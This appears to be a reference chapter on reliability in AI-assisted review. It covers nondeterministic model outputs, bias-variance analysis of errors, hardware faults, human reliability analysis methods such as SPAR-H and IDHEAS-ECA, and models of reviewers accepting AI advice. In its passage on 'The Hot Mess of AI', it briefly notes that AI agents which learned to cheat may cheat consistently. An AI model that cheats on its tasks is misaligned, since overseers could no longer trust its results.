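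Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers, because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The size of a batch, the group of requests a model processes together, can change the order in which the model adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who argue that this is a common reason for varying answers. The calculation may give the same result every time for a given batch, but a different result when the same request is in another batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the difference is in the last digits, but it can change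 the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. The answer can therefore depend on who else is using the service, even without a fault or a random draw.

A model's token probabilities may vary between runs even when its text stays the same, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recommends comparing those probabilities across runs. If "clear" is only slightly more probable than "suspicious" on every run, the clinic would see a consistent answer but could learn from the probabilities how close the decision was.

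### Separating consistent errors from varying ones

To find out whether a model errs consistently on a case, one can run it on that case many times. Score each run 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the share of right answers. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score of 1. A right answer contributes 0 and a wrong one contributes 1, so the error is 1 − p. It has two parts:

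error = bias² + variance

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The *bias* is the distance between the average score and a perfect one. The *variance* measures how much individual runs differ from the average. A model that is right in 90% of runs has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, which add up to an error of 0.10. A model that is right in 10% of runs has the same variance but a squared bias of 0.81, so its error is 0.90. Variance therefore makes up 90% of the first model's error and only 10% of the second's.

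Taking the majority answer from repeated runs improves accuracy only when the model is usually right. If the clinic uses five independent runs, the first model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99.1%, while the second model's falls from 10% to 0.9%.

A model that gets 90% of a clinic's 1,000 scans right in a single test might have a 90% chance of being right on every scan, or it might always be right on 900 scans and always wrong on the other 100. A single test cannot distinguish these cases because the score would be about the same in both. Taking a majority vote over the model's repeated answers for each scan would remove most of the errors in the first case and none in the second.

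In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about safety-related behaviour. They collected at least 30 answers per question. On the multiple-choice knowledge tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those tests includes the effect of the prompt as well as the random choice of words.

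Their main finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, since the pattern also held among answers to the same question. When they split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was less consistent, although its accuracy was similar.

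Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate test with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged. Averaging isn't possible once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

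A high variance share does not mean that a model is worse. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the share for a single question is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, where p is the probability of a right answer, so the share rises whenever the model improves. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the decomposition based on the probabilities of the answer options, which also reflects whether a model picks different wrong options from one run to the next.

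"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested models from 2025 on tasks with mostly clear targets and did not investigate why the models' inconsistency grows. They also believed that their tasks gave models no seriously mistaken goal to learn, so we can learn little from the results about agents that have learned to cheat, which may cheat quite consistently.

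Newer models are still inconsistent, even on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got every variant right on every try in 85.8% of the groups.

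The errors fell mostly in certain groups, as one would expect from capability limits rather than chance. Each group had 16 answers, from four tries at each of four variants. If each answer were independently right 97% of the time, a model would get all 16 right in about 61% of the groups. The actual figure was 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. These are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers built the exam from prompts on which at least one of five models had failed.

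### Tests that tell variation from faults

Kelly and colleagues define reliability as consistently correct output and explicitly exclude server stability. Repeated runs alone cannot separate the two, because random word choice makes answers vary even on perfect hardware, and a lasting fault can produce the same wrong answer every time. For example, a flipped bit in a stored parameter affects every run on that server until someone reloads the model. Separating them requires further tests that change one condition at a time.

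The table shows what to expect from three of them. In the rows for faults and bugs, the model would have answered correctly if everything had worked.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Repeat on the same server | Repeat with the random draw switched off | Run on a healthy server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent capability limit | Wrong almost every time | Wrong | Wrong |
| Capability limit plus random word choice | Sometimes wrong | Almost always the same answer, right or wrong | Sometimes wrong |
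| Brief bit flip | Right | Right | Right |
| Lasting chip defect | Often wrong | Often wrong | Right |
| Serving bug | Varies with hidden conditions | May still vary | Right only if the server lacks the bug |

An engineer can also keep the random draw but fix its *seed*, the starting number from which a program generates its draws. The same seed gives the same draws, so any variation that disappears when the seed is fixed came from random word choice. Variation that remains does not prove a fault. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports small differences at a few token positions across thousands of fixed-seed answers from OpenAI's service. Rounding that depends on the batch could explain them.

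A *replay* repeats the original request with the same model version, software, settings, seed and, ideally, batch. An engineer can then compare the intermediate numbers as well as the text. Altenbernd and colleagues applied this principle to training. With all seeds fixed, two fault-free training runs ended with identical parameters, so any difference came from an injected fault. Recomputing the latest training step was an effective repair. A clinic can replay a request only if its logs record the original conditions, and a customer of an online service usually can't control the batch.

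Running the request on other hardware helps to locate a defective chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta does this while training models on AMD chips. The company repeats a calculation and compares checksums, short numerical summaries of the results, to find steps whose results differ between runs. The system then compares results across the GPUs in each machine and removes the machine from service if one GPU's result differs from all the others. When run on machines before they join the training pool, the same check catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip vendor's tool.

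This comparison can fail if all the chips run the same faulty software, because they may agree on the wrong result. Running the code on a different kind of hardware can help. The code Anthropic used to demonstrate its third bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, which helped show that the problem lay in how the software ran on TPUs.

Brief faults are the hardest to confirm because they leave nothing to find afterwards. Suppose the engineer reruns the tumour scan 20 times with the usual settings and gets "suspicious" every time. A bit flip might explain the original "clear", but so might chance variation in the model's answers. A model that errs on this scan in 10% of runs would still have a 12% chance of being right 20 times in a row. Silent hardware faults are rare, so chance variation may well be the better explanation unless a hardware error appears in the logs.

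## Failures of human oversight and how they are estimated

The patient went home only because the radiologist accepted the clinic's AI system's output of "clear", whatever caused that output. Her acceptance was an oversight failure if she had a real opportunity to see that the output was wrong. If she didn't, the clinic needs to change how it organises the review.

### Three forms of oversight failure

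All three forms occur at the clinic. Per 1,000 scans, the radiologist accepts 30 incorrect outputs, rejects 18 correct ones and causes 2 incorrect outputs by loading another patient's scan. These figures are upper limits on her oversight failures, since she may not have had a real opportunity to avoid the error every time.

Wrong information can enter the pipeline before the model runs, as when a scan is linked to the wrong patient. The model may read the scan correctly, but its output is about someone else. If the radiologist accepts that output, the case can contain two oversight failures, the wrong link and the failure to catch it. A barcode linking each scan to its patient could prevent both. Nuclear analysts have a similar category. Bye, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, points out in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that maintenance work can introduce hidden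 failures that operators must handle later.

These forms describe what the reviewer did, but the remedy also depends on why the reviewer did it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, describe the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips, which are errors in carrying out an action, and mistakes, which are errors in planning it. A radiologist who clicks "accept" when she meant "reject" has made a slip, and a confirmation prompt might catch it. If she takes a tumour for scar tissue, she has made a mistake, and she will probably confirm her decision when prompted.

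### The opportunity condition

A reviewer has a real opportunity to decide correctly when she has enough time, the necessary information, the skill to interpret it and the authority to act on it. If one of these is missing, another reviewer in the same position would probably make the same error. The fault then lies in the design of the review, including the choice of reviewer.

Nuclear analysts use a similar condition when they decide whether operators could correct an earlier error. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method published in 2022, has four criteria. The operators must still be able to go back and do the failed task correctly, a cue must show that something is wrong, the cue must come early enough, and someone must be responsible for noticing it. If any criterion is not met, the analyst assumes that nobody corrects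 the error. The method accounts for skill separately, through factors such as training.

The opportunity condition would excuse every reviewer if it were applied too generously, because investigators can nearly always find some circumstance that contributed to an error. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators made errors while the control panel gave them unclear signals. Xiao and colleagues argue that the label "human error" tends to hide such underlying causes. Investigators can test for opportunity by giving the same case to several other qualified reviewers under the same conditions. The original reviewer had a real opportunity if nearly all of them catch the error, while the review is badly designed if almost none do. Results in between show that opportunity is a matter of degree, so recording the share of reviewers who caught the error is more informative than a yes-or-no judgment.

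Suppose a radiologist needs 30 seconds to read a scan carefully, but the clinic's software allows only eight. Missing a subtle tumour is then a design fault. If she has 60 seconds and uses eight, the miss is an oversight failure. A daily quota is harder to judge. A radiologist who must read 400 scans in eight hours has an average of 72 seconds for each, and can spend three minutes on a difficult one only by taking time from others. The clinic should then judge her opportunity to catch errors over the whole shift, including the effects of tiredness. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) note in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring.

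Suppose a doctor approves AI-written summaries of patient records but cannot open the records. If a summary omits an allergy, nothing on her screen reveals the omission, so her approval provides no check against it. But if the summary lists a penicillin allergy and also recommends penicillin, she has the information she needs to catch the error, and approving it is an oversight failure. A link to the full record helps only if she has time to use it. Bye, discussing the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight, asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" There cannot be for an omission that the reviewer has no means of discovering.

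### SPAR-H: a basic rate and eight conditions

When human failures are too rare to count, engineers use *human reliability analysis* (HRA) to estimate a *human error probability* (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions. SPAR-H, a widely used method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts with a basic error rate and multiplies it by factors that lower it for good conditions and raise it for bad ones.

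The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including a simple decision to act, and has a basic human error probability (HEP) of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button, and has a basic HEP of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out.

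The analyst then rates eight conditions. The method's 2005 worksheets give these multipliers for diagnosis when conditions are worse than normal:

| Condition | Multipliers |
|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate: failure certain |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; unavailable 50 |
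| Displays and controls | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit: failure certain |
| Work processes | Poor 2 |

Normal conditions have a multiplier of 1, and good ones can reduce the HEP. An obvious diagnosis, for example, has a multiplier of 0.1.

Suppose the task is to recognise and reject a wrong "clear" on a highly complex scan, under high stress. The HEP for diagnosis is

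0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.10.

If clicking "reject" has the basic human error probability for an action, 0.001, the chance of failing at either step is 0.10 + 0.001 − (0.10 × 0.001), or about 0.101.

Several bad conditions together can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The analyst then uses a corrected formula, in which N is the basic HEP and M is the product of the multipliers:

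HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1).

If the radiologist also has a poor display and too little training, then M = 5 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Simple multiplication would give an HEP of 10, while the corrected formula gives 10 / 10.99, or about 0.91.

Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same difficulty twice. If the radiologist is stressed only because the scan is complex, the analyst should rate the complexity and leave stress at normal, which halves the human error probability for diagnosis to 0.05. They also say that the analyst should give a condition a multiplier of 1 if there is too little information to rate it. An analyst who knows nothing about the display therefore gets the same result as one who has inspected it and found it adequate.

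The final steps are to adjust for dependence between successive errors and to check that the human error probability (HEP) is not implausibly small. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.00001 for a single task. They note that a man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, so an HEP that low would have to account for events that analysts normally ignore.

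The estimate of 0.10 is well below the 0.30 that the clinic found by counting how often its radiologist accepted wrong outputs. The clinic should trust its own count, because control-room work is a doubtful guide to reading scans and the example's ratings for complexity and stress are guesses.

### IDHEAS-ECA: mental functions and time

IDHEAS-ECA breaks a task into five functions, any of which can fail. A radiologist has to notice a shadow on a scan (detection), recognise it as a possible tumour (understanding), choose to call the patient back (decision-making) and enter that choice for the right patient (action execution). If another team books the appointment, the two teams also have to work together (interteam coordination).

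The analyst assesses 20 *performance-influencing factors*, grouped under environment, system, personnel and task. Three of them set the base error rate for each function: how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and whether the information is available and reliable. The other 17 can increase that rate. Where SPAR-H multiplies the effects of bad conditions, IDHEAS-ECA adds them. Suppose detection has a base rate of 0.02, and that a poor display would triple it and interruptions would double it. The combined rate is

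0.02 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.08,

compared with 0.12 if the effects multiplied. The NRC has interviewed developers of HRA methods as part of a project to evaluate the technical basis for this addition.

If understanding fails with probability 0.02 and the other functions are negligible, the probability of a cognitive failure, P_c, is 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or about 0.10. This figure assumes that the radiologist has enough time. The method calculates the probability that time runs out, P_t, separately and combines the two:

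HEP = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

To find P_t, the analyst estimates how much time people need and how much they have, including the variation in both. The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time people need, because a few crews take much longer than the rest. Suppose half of all scans take the radiologist more than 30 seconds and about two thirds take between 18 and 49 seconds. If the software files the AI's output when her time is up, her chance of letting a wrong output through depends heavily on the limit:

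| Time allowed per scan | P_t | HEP with P_c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 60 seconds | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 90 seconds | 0.01 | 0.11 |

These HEPs probably understate the effect of a short time limit. P_t assumes that people work at a normal pace, and the extra errors they make when they feel rushed count toward P_c, which the table holds constant.

An HEP therefore includes errors that are not the reviewer's fault. With a 40-second limit, most of the 0.35 comes from scans that the radiologist had no time to finish, which is a fault in the design of the review. P_c can also include errors caused by missing information. To count only oversight failures, the clinic would have to apply the opportunity condition to both parts of the HEP.

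### How well the estimates match real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared the predictions of 13 teams of analysts with the performance of 14 reactor crews in a simulator in Halden, Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and staff analysed their performance without knowing the predictions.

In one scenario, the crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. All 14 crews succeeded in the basic version, but when some radiation indicators also failed, seven did not meet the success criterion. In another scenario, with faulty water-level readings, some crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not analyse the level trends on their screens. Information on a screen may therefore be of little use to a reviewer whose other work takes all her attention.

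The predicted human error probabilities (HEPs) for the same task varied significantly between methods, and some were too low for the hardest tasks. The NRC report on the study suggests that some analysts left out diagnosis. Others correctly identified what would make a task difficult but did not raise the HEP to match. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread between calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", which presumably means nearly a factor of 1,000.

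Only one method in the Halden study had more than one team, so it was hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the disagreement. A later study at a US plant's training simulator had at least two teams for most methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that the human error probabilities of teams using the same method mostly differed by a factor of about ten or less. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other methods. Most methods ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, with a few exceptions, but many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task, which all four crews failed.

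A major reason for the differences was that analysts applying a method had to decide for themselves which steps to include, how long each would take and whether operators would correct their own errors. Studying the task in more detail did not necessarily improve the estimates. The teams still seemed to do better than those in the Halden study, perhaps because they had learned from it and could visit the plant and interview its staff.

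If analysts' estimates of the clinic's P(accepts | wrong) ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, the predicted number of wrong outputs that get through would range from 3 to 30 per 1,000 scans. The clinic could still use the estimates to compare two review procedures if the same analysts assessed both.

Such small studies can show that an estimate is far too low, but they cannot confirm that a low estimate is correct. If all four crews in a study fail, the true failure rate is above 47% at 95% confidence. If none fail, it is below 53%, which is consistent with a human error probability (HEP) of either 0.01 or 0.0001. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 crews with no failures.

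### New data from the US regulator

Xiao and colleagues list scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the persistent limitations of research on human error. In January 2025 the NRC released *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), which presents IDHEAS-DATA, the database behind the IDHEAS methods. In July it released *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025).

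According to the NRC's 2022 description of IDHEAS-ECA, the database sorts human error data from many sources by the function that failed and the conditions involved. The method's base rates and weights come from these data, and analysts can use the database to trace a number to its evidence. Verification covers how the data were sorted and evaluates the original sources, but good source data do not guarantee that the final human error probabilities (HEPs) match crews' actual error rates. Chang (2024), of the NRC, describes the IDHEAS tools for qualitative analysis as mature and says that current work focuses on improving HEP estimates.

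### Adapting the methods to AI advice

Bye thinks most modern HRA methods can still describe people who work with AI, because they start from the human role. He suggests AI may not introduce failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation. But he asks whether people who only monitor a system can still intervene after a long quiet period, and whether a generation that has only ever reviewed will have the skills to do so. If those skills fade, a reviewer can lose her real opportunity to catch errors even though her screen, time limit and authority stay the same.

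*Human Reliability Analysis*, a page on a personal wiki about nuclear safety, proposes three new events for analysts to include: following wrong AI advice, overriding right advice and failing to notice a hallucination. The third is largely a special case of the first, and the list omits the error of giving the AI wrong information. The page also suggests adding AI-related conditions to the eight already in SPAR-H. For cases in which AI advice makes a wrong action look right, it recommends ATHEANA, a method that searches for situations likely to lead people into error.

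Under the wiki page's proposal for IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst would treat the AI as a teammate and use the method's teamwork function. This does not fit the NRC's definition, which limits that function to coordination between separate groups of people. It seems simpler to treat AI advice as information that may be unreliable, since the method already has a factor for that. The analyst would still need to add the effect of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of it, instead of checking for oneself.

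Without agreed rules, analysts could get very different results for the same review. In SPAR-H, one analyst might treat a wrong "clear" as a misleading display, with a multiplier of 50, which gives an HEP of 0.50 for diagnosis. Another might rate the display as normal because the radiologist can see the scan herself, which leaves the HEP at 0.01. The 2005 worksheets have no rule for deciding which is right, because they were not designed for AI advice.

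According to the wiki page, no one has measured how often nuclear operators err when they use advice from a language model, so any human error probabilities (HEPs) for this work are illustrative. Analysts would need separate rates for accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, the time needed to check an answer, and the effect of AI advice on each of the method's basic rates. The page recommends simulator studies with AI advice to collect these data.

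The lack of data matters most where the safety target is strict. Bye contrasts AI systems that are right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. If an AI system gave wrong advice in 6% of cases and every accepted error caused a failure, operators could accept only about one in every 60,000 wrong answers and still meet that target. Whaley and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.0001 as the usual range of human error probabilities for operators responding to an accident. Even at the lowest of these probabilities, there would be six failures per million cases.

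A clinic can measure its own rates, but it needs many cases to estimate them precisely. Its radiologist accepted 30 of 100 wrong outputs, so the 95% confidence interval for her true acceptance rate is about 21% to 40%. For tumours that the AI missed, she accepted 6 of 10 wrong outputs, and the interval is about 26% to 88%.

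## Combining the components in one calculation

The clinic's event tree used a single error rate for the AI system and a single acceptance rate for the radiologist. Both rates differ from one kind of scan to another, and averages can lead the clinic to the wrong remedy. The same problem arises in breast-cancer screening, where a specialist called a *reader* examines breast X-rays (mammograms) and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models readers who use a tool that marks suspicious areas on the image. The paper considers only missed cancers, so every patient in its calculations has cancer. The same equations work for false alarms, with different numbers.

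### From a redundancy diagram to conditional probabilities

The tool's intended use suggests a simple diagram. The reader examines the mammogram alone, then looks at any further areas the tool has marked, and finally judges whether each area looks like cancer. The reader and the tool back each other up in finding the cancer, as a generator backs up the mains supply, but only the reader judges it. If all these failures were independent, the probability of missing a cancer would be

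P(miss) = D + (1 − D) × P(reader misjudges it),

where D = P(tool overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it). Suppose the tool overlooks 10% of cancers, and the reader overlooks 20% and misjudges 10%. Then D is 0.02 and P(miss) is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118.

Strigini and colleagues gave up this model because they could not justify its assumptions or see how to measure its terms. Cancers that are hard for the reader to spot may also be hard for the tool, which would make D larger than the product by the covariance between the two difficulties. Readers may search differently when they have the tool, so error rates from unaided readers may not apply. Finding an area and judging it may not be separate steps, which would make it hard to measure either one. Readers may also judge an area differently if the tool found it.

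Later observations supported these doubts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) report in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* that readers sometimes used the marks to decide whether to recall a patient, although the marks were meant only to draw attention. One reader said that without the mark she would probably have let a case go, but that she would probably recall the patient because of it. Some readers also treated the absence of marks as a reason not to recall.

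The model that Strigini and colleagues adopted instead makes no assumption about how the reader reaches a decision. Let Mf mean that the machine fails to mark the cancer, Ms that it succeeds, and Hf that the human fails to recall the patient. Then

P(Hf) = P(Hf | Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf | Mf) × P(Mf).

This is the same as adding up branches of the clinic's event tree. It holds no matter how strongly the tool influences the reader, because the two conditional probabilities already include that influence. Strigini and colleagues apply the equation to each class of case separately, then weight the results by the case mix.

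### An example with easy and difficult cancers

Their illustration has two classes of cancer. The numbers do not describe a real tool, but the paper calls their orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of cancers in the field | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tool fails, P(Mf) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails after the tool fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
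| Reader fails after the tool succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader fails overall, P(Hf) | 0.143 | 0.605 |

For difficult cancers, for example, P(Hf) is 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41 = 0.605. The field has a smaller proportion of difficult cancers than the trial, so the overall failure probability falls from 0.235 in the trial to 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189 in the field.

Suppose the tool's designers can reduce its misses tenfold, but only for one class of cancer. Easy cancers look like the better choice because they are nine times as common in the field.

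| Version of the tool | Failure probability in the trial | Failure probability in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Tenfold fewer misses on easy cancers | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Tenfold fewer misses on difficult cancers | 0.198 | 0.171 |

Per 1,000 cancers in the field, the improvement on easy cancers removes about 57 of the tool's misses but prevents only about 2 wrong decisions. The improvement on difficult cancers removes about 37 misses and prevents about 18 wrong decisions, so a designer who looked only at the tool's own accuracy would choose the wrong improvement.

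### The importance index and the floor

The reason is that the tool's failures matter much more for difficult cancers. Strigini and colleagues measure this with an *importance index*,

t = P(Hf | Mf) − P(Hf | Ms),

which is how much more often the reader fails when the tool has failed. It is 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for difficult ones. Substituting t into the model gives

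P(Hf) = P(Hf | Ms) + P(Mf) × t.

If the designers remove one tool miss, they therefore prevent t wrong decisions on average. Removing 57 misses on easy cancers prevents 57 × 0.04, or about 2, wrong decisions, and removing 37 on difficult cancers prevents 37 × 0.50, or about 18.

The equation also shows how far a better tool could reduce failures. With a perfect tool, one that marks every cancer, P(Mf) is zero, but the reader still fails with probability P(Hf | Ms). In the example, such a tool would reduce the probability of failure in the field only from 0.189 to 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166. Reducing it further would require readers to perform better when the tool is right, for instance through training. The calculation also assumes that readers respond to the tool's marks as before, but they might become less attentive as it improves.

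An index of 1 means the reader is right exactly when the tool is right. An index of 0 means the reader does equally well whether the tool is right or wrong, perhaps because she ignores it. Even then, the tool's marks might distract her and make her do worse than she would without it, so t does not measure the benefit of having the tool.

### Influence and shared difficulty

Strigini and colleagues warn that t can be high even when the tool has no influence on the reader. Suppose that half the cancers in a class are clear and half are faint, and that the reader ignores the tool. She and the tool each miss 10% of the clear cancers and 90% of the faint ones. Most of the tool's misses are then faint cancers, which she usually misses as well. She fails on 82% of the cancers the tool missed and 18% of those it marked, so t is 0.64. Strigini and colleagues therefore suggest that "coherence index"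 may be a better name for t.

One can check for this by having people judge the same cases without the AI. Any difference in their error rates between the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong must then come from the cases themselves. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 patients, 60 of whom had cancer, once with the tool and once without it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives similar counts for 21 endoscopists who judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions. The table shows how often people were wrong.

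| Cases | AI wrong: without its help | AI wrong: with its help | AI right: without its help | AI right: with its help | Gap without help | Gap with help (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with cancer | 57.1% | 59.4% | 14.0% | 12.4% | 43.1 points | 47.0 points |
| Mammograms without cancer | 18.9% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 9.7% | 3.4 points | 10.3 points |
| Bowel lesions | 47.9% | 58.2% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 33.9 points | 52.7 points |

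For patients with cancer, 43 of the 47 points of the gap were there without the tool. The tool appeared to add about 4 points, and neither of the changes behind that figure was statistically significant. A follow-up experiment with more cancers that the tool had missed found a larger effect. For healthy patients, about two thirds of the gap appeared only with the tool, mainly because readers recalled fewer of the patients whose images it left unmarked. The endoscopists' gap grew by 19 points with the AI. They did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, although a second look at each clip may also have changed some of their decisions.

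The difference matters when a hospital decides whether to buy a better tool. The mammography tool was wrong on about a quarter of the cancers, and readers using it missed 24.2% of all cancers. Its correct marks reduced readers' misses by only 1.6 percentage points. If a perfect tool's marks helped equally little on the cancers that this tool missed, readers would still miss about 55% of those and 23% of all cancers. Taken at face value, the floor would put the overall miss rate with a perfect tool at 12.4%, about half the current rate.

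A better estimate would separate the tool's effect by reader and case. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini developed a regression method for this in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) and applied it to the same 50 readers and 180 mammograms.

### Adding random faults

Strigini and colleagues make no distinction between a limit of the tool's algorithm and a mistake in its code. A model with three components separates the causes of wrong advice. The following example is this reference's own, with made-up numbers. A hospital uses a language model to recommend drug doses, and a pharmacist approves or changes each recommendation. Let C mean that the advice is wrong through a capability limit and R that it is wrong through a random fault. An error counts as R only if the model would have given the right dose without the fault, so no error belongs to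 both. Then

P(failure) = P(C) × P(accepts | C) + P(R) × P(accepts | R) + P(right) × P(spoils | right).

"Accepts" here includes replacing one wrong dose with another, and "spoils" means changing a right dose to a wrong one. The model gives wrong advice through capability limits in 4% of cases and through random faults in 1%. The pharmacist accepts 30% of the capability errors and 10% of the fault errors, and spoils 0.5% of the right advice:

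0.012 + 0.001 + 0.00475 = 0.01775, or 1.775%.

| Advice | Recommendations | Share that end in a wrong dose | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong through a capability limit | 4,000 | 30% | 1,200 |
| Wrong through a random fault | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Right | 95,000 | 0.5% | 475 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.775% | 1,775 |

Each of the first 1,300 wrong doses needed both wrong advice and the pharmacist's acceptance, so the rows are not shares of blame. If the pharmacist or a doctor sometimes typed in the wrong patient's weight, the table would need a fourth row for wrong information. A hospital with several kinds of patient would also calculate the total for each kind and weight the totals by its case mix.

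The importance index is 0.30 − 0.005 = 0.295 for capability errors and 0.10 − 0.005 = 0.095 for fault errors, where 0.005 is the failure rate if the advice were always right. If the acceptance rates stay the same, halving the capability errors prevents 590 wrong doses per 100,000 recommendations, while eliminating random faults prevents only 95. A hospital that knew only the pharmacist's average acceptance rate for wrong advice, 26%, would expect eliminating faults to prevent 255.

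### When review does more harm than good

Review reduces errors only if it corrects more recommendations than it makes wrong. The pharmacist corrects 3,700 wrong recommendations and changes 475 right ones to wrong ones. If she did this to more than 3.9% of the right ones, the hospital would make fewer errors by always following the model. This limit falls as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more right ones that review could make wrong.

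Published rates are often above 3.9%. In the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, people made the wrong final decision in 5.5% to 20% of cases where the AI was right and 14% to 71% of cases where it was wrong. The AI erred in 17% to 30% of cases, so reviewers had many more errors to correct than they would with the hospital's model. Even so, the final decisions were more accurate than the AI alone in only three of the seven datasets. Most of the studies used simulated AI advice, and their rates may not apply to a pharmacist checking doses.

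An acceptance rate can also combine two kinds of error. The pharmacist may have chosen the same wrong dose herself, or she may have had the right dose in mind and let the model change her mind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two in a formula for the accuracy of people who receive AI advice:

accuracy = P(both right) + P(only the person right) × P(keeps own answer) + P(only the AI right) × P(switches).

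Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, people kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 80% of cases, but switched to the AI's right answer in only 34%. The AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases. In about 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, and people switched to the wrong answer in a fifth of these, or about 2.6% of all cases. In the other 10%, the person was initially wrong too. By this rough calculation, about four fifths of the wrong advice that people accepted matched a mistake they had already made. Warning people not to trust the AI too much would do little to prevent those errors.

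Berger and colleagues tested another procedure, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Compared with giving people AI advice, it raised accuracy by about 10 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 12 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the procedure was more accurate overall, and in every dataset. If the two effects stayed the same, it would be less accurate than giving people AI advice if the AI were right in less than about 53% of cases. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

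### Why garbled output may be easier to catch

The example gives random faults a lower acceptance rate because some of them produce obviously broken output. A pharmacist can reject a string of stray characters or a dose of 5,000 litres without working out the right dose. To catch a wrong but ordinary-looking dose, she has to check it against the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs.

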